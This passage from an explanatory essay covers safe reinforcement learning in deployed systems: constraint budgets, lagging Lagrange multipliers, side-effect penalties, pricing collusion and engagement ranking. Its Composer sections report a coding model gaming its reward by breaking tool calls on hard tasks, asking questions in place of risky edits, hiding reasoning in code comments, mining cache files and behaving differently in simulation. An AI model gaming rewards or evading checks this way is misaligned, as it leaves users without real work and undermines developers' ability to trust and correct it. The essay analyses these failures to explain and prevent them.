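*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) makes two general objections to fixed penalties. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty weight, so designers have to train a system to discover what a given weight does. If the weight is too small, the system behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. Second, a weight that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not prevent violations during training. This matters more for a continuously learning system because its training has no end.

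### Budgets

Ray and colleagues prefer to let designers state how much violation they will accept and leave the training to find the weight. The standard mathematical form comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the usual model of states, actions and rewards. Altman's version adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a budget d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

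Here J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect and J_C(π) the total cost it can expect.

A budget *binds* when the policy that would earn the most reward without it exceeds the limit d. The best permitted policy then uses the whole budget. Suppose the dispatcher may cancel an average of ten orders a day. Policy A earns the most reward but cancels 20 a day, and policy B cancels five. The company could run A on a third of days and B on the rest, for an average of (20 + 5 + 5)/3 = 10 cancellations. This mixture stays within the budget and earns more than B alone, because A earns more than B. Mixing in A would likewise improve any other policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

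In the earlier example of 100 orders, each cancelled difficult order raises the score by 0.4, so the dispatcher cancels ten of the 20, the most the constraint allows, and scores 60 instead of 56. This satisfies the constraint as written, but a manager who chose ten as the most she would tolerate in a bad week now gets an average of ten every week.

The budget also limits only the average. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks for testing methods of this kind. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, each attempt, or *episode*, lasts 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's total, and the limit is an average total of 25 per episode. A robot that made no unsafe contact in 39 episodes but did so at every step of the fortieth would average exactly 25.

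Real training runs produce milder versions of this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trained a simulated swimming robot under the same limit of 25. With one established method, the robot's average cost was 21.34, but 37.85% of its episodes exceeded the limit.

Designers can choose a stricter formula that limits either the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, called conditional value at risk. The robot with one disastrous episode in forty would fail a test on its worst 5% of episodes, because the worst two cost 500 on average. Both formulas need data from enough bad episodes to make an estimate, and a deployed system should avoid collecting such data.

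### A price that lags behind

Training programs commonly enforce a budget with a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. They train the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and adjust λ as they go:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. When the cost is above the budget the price rises, and when the policy becomes cautious the price can fall. Nobody has to guess the weight in advance.

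The weakness is that λ rises only after violations have happened and takes time to reach a new level when conditions change, because it is a running total of past overruns.

Suppose the dispatcher's λ goes up by 0.002 each night for every cancellation above ten and down by 0.002 for every one below. In ordinary weather, with 20 orders a day at a 30% chance, λ hovers around 0.4. At 0.39 the dispatcher cancels all 20 orders, and λ rises to 0.41. At 0.41 it cancels none, and λ falls back to 0.39, so cancellations average ten a day even though no single day has ten.

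Then it snows for five days, and 50 orders a day have only a 10% chance of success. Attempting one of these loses 0.8 on average, which is more than the penalty λ of 0.41 for cancelling it, so the dispatcher cancels all of them. λ rises by 0.08 each night and passes 0.8 only after the fifth, when the dispatcher has already cancelled 250 orders against an allowance of 50. When the snow melts, λ is at 0.81 and falls by only 0.02 a night. For the next 21 days the dispatcher cancels nothing, including orders that the budget would have let it cancel. Over the 26 days it averages 9.6 cancellations a day, so the monthly report shows that it kept to its budget.

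This example assumes that the dispatcher responds to a new price immediately. A real policy also takes time to learn, which lengthens the delay. Raising α makes the price react sooner but also swing more widely in calm weather.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same fault in control engineering terms. A multiplier that only adds up past errors reacts late, overshoots and then oscillates. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also attributes the failure of most methods it compared to oscillation near the limit. An older remedy, PID control, makes the multiplier respond to the current excess over the limit and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. Zhang and colleagues propose another, ADRC, which estimates and corrects for drifting conditions and tightens the limit gradually at the start of training. They tested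 the original multiplier, PID and ADRC on simulated cars, with a limit of 25 and five runs of each. The table gives the share of training episodes that broke the limit.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car driving in circles | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Racing car reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racing car pushing a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |

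The averages hide large differences between runs, often of around 20 percentage points, and the researchers were testing their own method against its rivals. On the same tasks with a four-legged robot, even the plain multiplier rarely broke the limit, except in circling, where it did so in 14% of episodes. Still, even ADRC, which had the lowest rate on all four car tasks, broke the limit in about half the episodes on three of them. A developer who trains in a simulator can ignore violations during training because they affect no one, but a system that learns in service trains on customers' orders, so its violations affect those customers.

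A single multiplier also cannot enforce a rule that must hold in every state, because it applies one weight to the total constraint cost of an episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such methods fundamentally ill-equipped to enforce these rules. A dispatcher with one penalty weight for cancellations across the city could stay within its citywide limit while making all the cancellations it is allowed in one neighbourhood.

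### How well budgets held in tests

In the 2019 tests, Ray and colleagues compared methods on 18 tasks with three runs of each. They scored every method against PPO, a widely used algorithm that here ignored the costs. PPO with a multiplier reduced the amount by which costs exceeded the limit to 2.6% of PPO's, but it earned only 24% of PPO's reward. TRPO-Lagrangian, a similar algorithm with a multiplier, reduced the excess to 1.8% and kept 33% of the reward. CPO, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78% of the reward but still had 59% of the excess. The multiplier methods therefore controlled average costs well but lost much of the reward, and PPO with a multiplier earned nothing on the tasks with a four-legged robot. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and warned that the results did not show any method's best possible performance.

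In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) offer a faster successor with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran each method ten times per task and called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. The table shows the share of tasks on which some of these methods were safe.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 25% | 12% | 0% |
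| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| FOCOPS, which also restricts the size of each update | 75% | 88% | 88% |

The fixed penalty did well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones, as expected if a weight that suits one setting fails in another. The plain multiplier was the safest method overall, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level. Tuning may explain some of this. In a block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three methods, including the plain multiplier, from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

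A robot can avoid hazards without losing much performance. In one episode that Tomilin and colleagues illustrate, a robot trained to respect the budget went around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while a robot that drove straight through them reached 33.

These results are good evidence that multipliers can hold an average in a simulator, but weaker evidence about deployment, because the robot and the rule for counting costs stay the same throughout each run in both sets of tasks. Conditions change in a live system, and those changes make the multiplier lag. In both studies, policies are judged by their averages, so the swimmer that went over its limit in more than a third of episodes would have counted as safe.

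### Limits on a measured quantity

Here the designers choose a measurement and require it to stay below some limit. The system can then lower the measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues mention models that learn to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric, although they don't say whether Cursor's own agent, Composer, did so. A typical complexity metric counts the branches in each function, the points where the program can go one way or another. If the limit is ten, a function with 24 branches fails, but the same code passes when split into three functions with eight branches each. The program still has 24 branches, and a person reading it now has to look in three places.

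A limit can also take the form of a charge that grows with the measurement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a later version of the agent. Cursor wanted it to answer easy requests quickly while thinking longer about hard ones, so it subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

The quantity x is a weighted sum of the amounts of text in the model's thinking, its tool inputs and outputs, and its final message, along with its numbers of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q control how quickly the penalty's growth slows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. An extra step therefore adds much more to the penalty on a quick task than on a long one.

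The penalty usefully taught the model to make several tool calls at once instead of one after another. But during training, Cursor also noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the terminal and neglecting its other tools. The comments may appear because text written into a file counts less toward x than text written while thinking, so moving the reasoning there would lower the penalty without reducing the effort. Cursor hasn't published the weights used in x or a diagnosis, and the habit may have another cause. The user is left with comments that serve no purpose in the program. Cursor says it occasionally adds further rewards to correct such behaviour.

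### Exclusion rules and the Composer case

Developers often have good reason to leave some data out of training, for example when a record is incomplete or a software error has corrupted it. An exclusion rule multiplies each sample's contribution to the policy gradient by 1 if the sample passes a test and by 0 if it doesn't. The dispatcher's original scoring had such a rule, which excluded cancelled orders. The best-documented example from a live product comes from Composer.

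Cursor trains Composer partly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that these environments reproduce a computer well but the person directing Composer poorly, so the company also trains on live use. It releases a checkpoint, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user sessions, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights and tests the new version on several test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data still comes from the current model or one very close to it. Training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

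Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test on users of Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Cursor does not report margins of error or how long the test lasted. Whether edits stay and whether users complain are also close to the signals that the training rewards, so they are not an independent check on the training.

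Composer exploited the exclusion rule through its tool calls, which are the requests it writes to read a file or run a command. If a request doesn't follow a fixed format, the call is invalid and the tool cannot run. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned that if it deliberately produced an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, it would never receive a negative reward.

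The policy gradient can produce this behaviour without a plan, although the words "worked out" and "deliberately" suggest one. A discarded sample gives no gradient, so no update directly makes the broken call more likely. On a hard task, though, most valid attempts fail and earn a negative reward, and training lowers their probability. The probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, so the probability lost by failing attempts goes to the alternatives. Some goes to better attempts, if the model has any, and the rest goes to options that training never punishes, including the broken call. On easy tasks, valid attempts succeed, and rewarding them makes broken calls less likely. The model therefore ends up breaking its calls mainly on tasks that look hard, which resembles a deliberate strategy.

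This kind of growth can be hard to spot early. Suppose that on a hard task the model can make only a valid call, which always fails and earns −1, or a broken call, which Cursor discards. Let b be the probability of the broken call. If the policy has one adjustable score for each option, the simplest standard design, b grows at a rate proportional to b²(1 − b)², so it rises about 67 times as fast at 20% as at 2%. A monitor could show a low, almost flat rate of broken calls for many updates before a sudden increase.

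Whether a system learns to make broken calls depends on how its training program averages rewards. Many programs subtract an average from each reward before using it. If the average covers all tasks, valid attempts at hard tasks usually score below it, so broken calls become more likely. If the program instead compares several attempts at the same task and leaves the broken ones out of the average, the upward and downward pushes on the valid attempts cancel, and broken calls become no more likely on average. That comparison is easy in a simulator but difficult in live use, where a user makes a request once and sees one response. Jackson and colleagues do not say which method Cursor used.

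They also do not say how Cursor discovered the broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by including these calls as negative examples, so that whenever the model makes a broken call, training lowers the probability of another. This is like charging the dispatcher for cancellations, and it has a similar drawback if the model has no better option when it cannot do a task, such as admitting that it can't.

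The fix also weakens as tasks get longer. Cursor notes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that one failed tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward, so the model gets almost no information about what it did wrong. Cursor's newer method inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. It records how the hint changes the model's probabilities, then trains the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the hint.

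Language model developers have had trouble with another exclusion rule. Training cuts off answers that reach the maximum length, and some developers exclude these answers to avoid punishing reasoning that might have turned out well. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* summarises mixed results from other groups. One found that the practice improved accuracy and clarity on short and medium problems, while another found that answers grew longer too quickly. The gradient argument predicts this growth, because an answer that runs over the limit avoids the score for failing. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept the overlong answers in.

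### Questions in place of edits

Composer's other exploit involved the part of its reward that depends on the edits it makes, which includes a penalty for unwanted ones. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise than a broken call, which is always a fault. Clarifying questions are often the right response to an ambiguous instruction, and Cursor wants Composer to ask them, so anyone who read a single conversation might have thought the model was being careful. The problem showed only in the rate of editing across many conversations.

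Jackson and colleagues write that because of a quirk in the reward function, which they do not describe, the incentive to ask questions instead of making edits never reversed, and that editing rates would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. With an ordinary penalty, the drift towards questions would stop by itself, because once the model had given up its riskiest edits, those that remained would be worth making.

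One design that would have this effect scores each edit relative to the average edit and gives every question a zero. Suppose a model makes five equally common kinds of edit, which users accept 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. The average is 60%, so the 20% and 40% edits score below zero and the model learns to ask questions instead. The average of the remaining three kinds is 80%, so the 60% edits now score below zero too. Once the model stops making those, the average rises to 90% and it stops making the 80% edits as well. It ends up making only the edits that users always accept, even though users accepted the 60% and 80% edits more often than not. Cursor's reward may have worked differently, but the example shows how a penalty aimed at the worst edits can eliminate most edits.

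Cursor says it caught the problem "through monitoring" and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. It published a chart of the editing rate but not the new formula.

### Are exploits harder to get away with in live use?

Jackson and colleagues claim that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulated training, but also harder for the model to get away with. They argue that the risk is bigger because the model can exploit any weak point in how the company collects data, turns it into a signal and computes the reward. This argument is reasonable, but they don't support it by measuring how often exploits occur in each kind of training.

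They expect users to make exploits harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, but such a reward would leave nothing to exploit. In practice, users can correct the model only if they notice a failure and their negative reaction lowers the reward.

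| Failure | Would users notice? | Would the reward record it? |
|---|---|---|
| An edit that breaks the program at once | Yes | Yes, if they undo it or complain |
| A broken tool call on a hard task | Probably, since the task fails | No, under the original exclusion rule |
| A question in place of a useful edit | Perhaps, though it looks reasonable | No, until Cursor changed the reward |
| Code split up to satisfy a metric | Rarely | Yes, but as an improvement |
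| A security flaw that surfaces months later | Not in time | No |

Cursor's two cases give the claim little support. Composer's users must have seen tasks fail after broken calls, but the exclusion rule discarded those sessions. In the case of the clarifying questions, users' reactions did not stop the drift, and the company caught it through monitoring. Composer usually receives a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the reward also misses faults that take longer to appear. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result, and argues that feedback on finished work will be rarer but clearer.

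Exploits in simulated training are also sometimes noticed. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor deleted features from programs and asked the model to write them again. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover the description of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. There were no users to report these workarounds, and Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools. Monitoring is the only detection method the company reports in either setting.

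Live training may have the advantage of avoiding some exploits that exist only in simulators. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulation that it does not use in production. If so, the simulated tests Cursor runs before each release may not show how a checkpoint will behave with users. Cassano was speaking on an investor's podcast and gave no figures.

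Almost everything known about the Composer case comes from Cursor. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing faults in its own product, and both exploits follow from the reward rules it describes, so its account is credible but incomplete. Cursor has not said how many sessions contained a broken call, how many checkpoints passed before it noticed either problem, or how it confirmed that the fixes worked. It also could report only the exploits it found.

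## What side effects do deployed learning systems cause?

When Composer broke its own tool calls, the programmer who had asked for the work lost out. But side effects often harm people who never used the system. For example, one of the dispatcher's hurried couriers might knock down a pedestrian who has never ordered from the service.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path and the reward counts only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The reward gives it no reason to protect anything else, so it may destroy other things for even a tiny gain in speed. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues expect such side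 effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb surroundings that may already reflect what people want.

### Effects that appear only after release

Developers can foresee and prevent some side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, classifies those that come to light only when a system is in use. These can occur even when the system's goal is well chosen. In Boston, self-driving cars correctly programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not leave the street. The cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds, and the developers later added it. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

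| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes a pedestrian, or fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Paint covers a mark on a wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car cannot avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may detect a scratch it has made without any sign that the scratch is unwelcome |

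The classification also covers how often an effect occurs, whether it is certain or random, and whether it stops the system from finishing its task. Effects that stop the task are easier to find than the dispatcher's dangerous deliveries, because those deliveries still arrive on time.

Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not to justify withdrawing the product. If they are right, developers have to fix these effects while the system stays in service. If the system is still learning, the effects may become more common in the meantime.

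What a system can observe depends partly on what its designers choose to measure. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors detect only the road surface. This simplifies the makers' problem but leaves pedestrians more responsible for their own safety. Side effects can also reach neighbouring systems. A thermostat that adapts its settings may warm a house enough to make other appliances use more electricity, and its reward does not include the electricity bill.

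### Pricing programs

A seller's pricing program is normally rewarded for profit, which leaves out what buyers lose when they pay more. In a competitive market, rivals limit that loss because a seller who charges too much loses customers.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning programs would keep competing. The programs used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation and corrects it after every result, much as Lyft's system corrects its estimate of a driver's earnings. Acting as sellers, the programs repeatedly set prices in a standard economic model of a market with few firms. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate.

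Prices stayed high because a price cut by one program triggered a period of punishment, after which the programs gradually returned to cooperation. In an invented example, two sellers each earn 10 a day at the competitive price and 20 a day if both charge more. A seller who undercuts the other earns 30 for one day. If three days at the competitive price follow, the undercutter earns 60 over the four days, compared with 80 for leaving the price alone. A program can learn from experience that undercutting doesn't pay, without any concept of an agreement.

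The finding held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, and added several kinds of uncertainty. The programs were learning while they traded, and the researchers controlled everything else, so the causal claim is secure within the simulation. But the simulation shows only that programs of this type can learn to keep prices high. Real sellers may use other methods, and their markets may change too quickly for a program to learn a stable pattern of punishment.

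Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they searched each station's price records for abrupt changes that suggested it had. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widespread.

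Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. If a new road brings more traffic past a station, its owner might both buy the software and raise prices, even if the software has no effect on prices. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an *instrument*, a factor that influences whether a station adopts the software but should be unrelated to conditions on its street.

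Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in an earlier working paper that in places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. A 28% rise would take a margin of 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents, adding €1.40 to a 50-litre fill.

This pattern is good evidence of weaker competition, because software that merely predicted demand better should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. The causal claim is less certain than in the simulation, because it assumes that headquarters changed nothing else that affected margins when it adopted the software. A general order to charge more is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

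The researchers inferred the software's presence from prices and could not inspect how it set them, so the study does not establish that the software was learning in use. A fixed rule, such as matching the rival's price within minutes, might also discourage price cuts. The German evidence is therefore consistent with what Calvano and colleagues found but does not confirm that learning was the cause.

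Cursor's argument that users expose a system's faults does not help much here, because a driver does not know what petrol would have cost in a more competitive market and the station's owner may not object to the higher margin.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies commonly rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, shares and likes. This score does not measure how a post makes people feel about one another. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The researchers registered their plan before the study began, which limited their freedom to pick whichever comparison gave a striking result.

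Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse, and they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected.

The evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified this content is fairly strong. Pandey and Milli, two of the researchers, describe the study as a randomised controlled experiment in a summary with the same title. Comparing the ranked feed with a newest-first feed separates the effect of the ranking from how angry people's posts were at the time. The comparison cannot show whether seeing such posts for months changes anyone's politics. It also doesn't show whether Twitter's model was learning during the study, because a frozen model that predicts clicks could favour the same posts.

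Milli and colleagues also considered ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it might also reinforce echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already share.

A newest-first feed is also biased, because people who post constantly take up more of it. An experiment by Northwestern University (2026) compared such a feed with two others. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating platforms such as X and Meta. The other made very frequent posters and toxic posts less prominent and favoured constructive dialogue. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The feed favouring constructive dialogue reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The researchers built the engagement algorithm themselves, so the experiment tested that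 style of ranking rather than X's or Meta's own systems.

### Two ways to penalise side effects

These studies find side effects one at a time, after they occur. A general penalty for side effects would discourage a system from causing even those its designers had not thought of. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising "change to the environment", which requires a way to measure change.

*Relative reachability* measures change by what has become impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2019). The system maximises

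r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_t, b_t).

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t the present state, a_t the action and β the weight on the penalty. The baseline b_t is the state that would have existed otherwise, and d measures how far the present state falls short of it:

d(s_t, b_t) = (1/N) Σ_s max(0, R(b_t, s) − R(s_t, s)).

The sum runs over all N possible states. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the system can get from state x to state s, and 0 if not. The penalty is then the share of states that the system could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

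Suppose the robot's room has four possible states, with the box at its start or its destination and the vase whole or broken. The robot can push the box back but cannot mend the vase. If it had done nothing, it could still reach all four states. The same is true if it takes the box around the vase, so d = 0. If it goes straight through the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so d = 2/4 = 0.5.

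Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 3 points for the time the direct route takes, or 5 for the detour. Without a penalty for side effects, the direct route wins by 7 to 5. With β at 10 and the penalty charged once at the end, the direct route scores 7 − 5 = 2, so the robot takes the detour. This works without a specific rule about vases, but the description of the room has to include the vase. If the state recorded only the position of the box, both routes would have a penalty of zero.

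*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), asks how well the system could still pursue other goals. The designers choose n auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the system could expect to earn on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. A simple form of the penalty is

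(λ/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to return the box to its start, each worth 1. Breaking the vase lowers the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The average change is 0.5, so with λ at 10 the penalty is 5, as before.

The two measures differ when a system gains an ability. If the robot picks up a key and an auxiliary goal is to enter a locked store room, the value of that goal rises from 0 to 1. Attainable utility preservation penalises this rise because its formula takes the absolute difference, while relative reachability penalises only losses. Penalising gains might be useful, since Amodei and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water. They also considered penalising influence measured in bits of information.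 By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that relative reachability may penalise beneficial side effects because it does not account for what people want. For example, it could penalise a robot for permanently repairing a dangerous socket.

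### What would have happened otherwise?

Both formulas compare the present with a baseline. Amodei and colleagues found difficulties with this even in a room with one box, where it is easy to say what would have happened if the robot had stood still. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot will resist any change, including changes other people make. If the baseline is what would happen if the robot stopped acting, a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box has no harmless way to stop.

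In *Challenges for using impact regularizers to avoid negative side effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans argue, according to Saisubramanian and colleagues' summary, that a system's behaviour is sensitive to the choice of baseline and to how designers measure distance from it. They also argue that impact regularizers require knowledge of how the environment works. Choosing a baseline, measuring distance from it and understanding the environment all become harder when a system has been acting on its surroundings for months.

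Suppose the food-delivery company switched the dispatcher on in January and wants to penalise its side effects in September. It could choose any of these baselines:

| Baseline | Difficulty by September |
|---|---|
| The city as it was in January | The dispatcher pays for every change since then, including restaurants that closed for other reasons |
| The city as it would be if the dispatcher had never acted | The company might have hired people to assign orders, or gone out of business |
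| What would happen if the dispatcher did nothing tonight | No food would arrive, so cancelling an order counts as no change |
| What the company's previous dispatch system would do | The old system's harms count as normal, and nobody knows which customers it would have kept |

The third baseline would defeat the purpose of the penalty. If the dispatcher had done nothing, the 20 customers whose difficult orders it cancelled would still have gone without dinner, so the cancellations would carry no penalty. The penalty would instead apply to delivering the food, because that changes the outcome.

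Doing nothing for one night is also a poor comparison if harm takes time to appear. A customer on the edge of town may put up with late meals for a month before leaving, so the number of customers tomorrow is the same whether or not tonight's deliveries are late. By the time she leaves, the new baseline includes the past month's late meals, and her departure no longer seems to depend on any one night's decision. The company could instead use a model to project both versions of the city several months ahead, but then the penalty would be only as good as the model. Months of recommendations or deliveries may also have changed what customers want, which makes it unclear which preferences the projection should use.

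The fourth baseline is the most practical. Amodei and colleagues proposed a similar one, a safe but less effective starting policy. A company can measure part of this baseline by leaving the old system running in a few districts. Lyft did this by switching its new algorithm on and off for whole regions. The comparison becomes less reliable as couriers and customers cross the boundaries, or as the two sets of districts become less alike.

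The pricing and ranking studies also needed baselines. Calvano and colleagues could compare prices with a competitive price because they had built the market. Assad and colleagues used stations that did not adopt the software as a baseline, and Milli and colleagues used the newest-first feed. If every petrol station in Germany had adopted the software on the same day, its effect on margins would have been much harder to measure.

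### Learning about side effects from people

Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) took another approach, in which the system starts with no knowledge of its side effects and people tell it about them. A separate model learns from this feedback to predict the penalty for actions that nobody has rated. The system then makes a new plan that causes as little harm as possible while still performing its task almost as well as it can. The researchers call the permitted loss of performance *slack*.

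For example, if a robot can push a box over a rug in 10 steps or around it in 13, it needs a slack of 3 steps to keep the rug clean. With a slack of 2, it will push the box over the rug. The method makes this trade-off explicit but puts the task first, so Saisubramanian and colleagues do not recommend it for safety-critical harms.

They tested it in two small simulated worlds. In one, a robot pushed a box across a 15-by-15 grid, with a penalty of 5 for mild damage to some surfaces and 10 for severe damage to others. In the other, a car could splash people by driving fast through puddles. The results depended on the form of the feedback.

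| Feedback | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | Much less harm after 500 queries | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Approval or rejection of randomly chosen actions | Much less harm after 500 queries | Rejection of all harmful actions hides which are worst |
| Rejection of severe harm only | Less effective | The system never learns about mild harm |
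| Corrections while the system works | Needed few examples | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations of the task | Better than no feedback, but more of them did not always help | No information about places the demonstrations missed |
| The system's own experiments in a simulator | Effective after a reasonable number of attempts | Unsafe in some real settings |

When harm was unavoidable, the strict form of approval did worse because it marked every route as unacceptable and gave the robot no way to choose the least damaging one.

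Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a modified version of relative reachability. It performed poorly when its penalty model was learned from feedback, however much feedback it received. It did much better, and sometimes came close to the best possible result, when it had a perfect model of the side effects, which designers seldom have.

Feedback also failed when the system's description of its surroundings left out whatever caused the harm. The researchers removed surface type from the robot's state, as a designer might if it seemed irrelevant to pushing boxes. People then approved of pushing in one place and objected to it in another, and the robot could not tell the two places apart. The dispatcher would have the same problem if the company penalised it for accidents but gave it no information about traffic or how fast its couriers rode.

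### Changing the surroundings instead

Moving a vase out of a robot's way can be easier than teaching the robot to avoid it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this approach *environment shaping*. The system shows a person some sample routes. The person estimates the harm and picks the change to the environment that gives the largest reduction in harm minus the cost of the change. The system then plans again, and the person drops the change if the system can no longer do its task well enough. Amazon also changed its warehouses to improve its robots' performance, for example by covering skylights to reduce glare.

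In the box-pushing test, the person could choose from 24 changes to the environment. The test assigned a penalty of 5 for damaging a rug or vase, 1 for moving the vase, and 0.2 per unit for most other changes. After seeing at most five sample routes, the person could find a change that prevented the damage, and considering only three suitably varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24. Shaping the environment can also prevent harm that the robot could not avoid by itself. For example, a protective sheet works even if the rug covers the whole floor.

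In the harder driving test, the car ran into potholes, and the person could get them filled or lower the speed limit. Trying every available change eliminated the harm after ten sample routes, but trying only four just reduced it. The researchers had to let the car's travel cost rise by up to 25%, because the car could avoid the potholes only by slowing down or taking a longer route.

For a continuously learning system, it matters whether a safeguard works for every policy or only the current one. Moving the rug out of the robot's path protects it only until the robot learns a new path, whereas removing it from the room protects it whatever the robot learns. A food-delivery company could likewise persuade the city to close one street to couriers, but after a few updates the couriers might be speeding down the next street. Better bicycle lanes across the city would protect more people for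 longer, although the city would probably pay for them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI notes that self-driving cars may impose similar costs on cities, such as new signs and special lanes.

Both methods come from simulations in which feedback is accurate and prompt, and a certain action in a certain place always causes harm. Feedback works only for harm that appears at once, while shaping can also handle harm that builds up over a sequence of actions, if the person can recognise it. High petrol prices and lost customers are difficult for either method because no single action causes them and no supervisor sees them happen.

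### Outsiders during training

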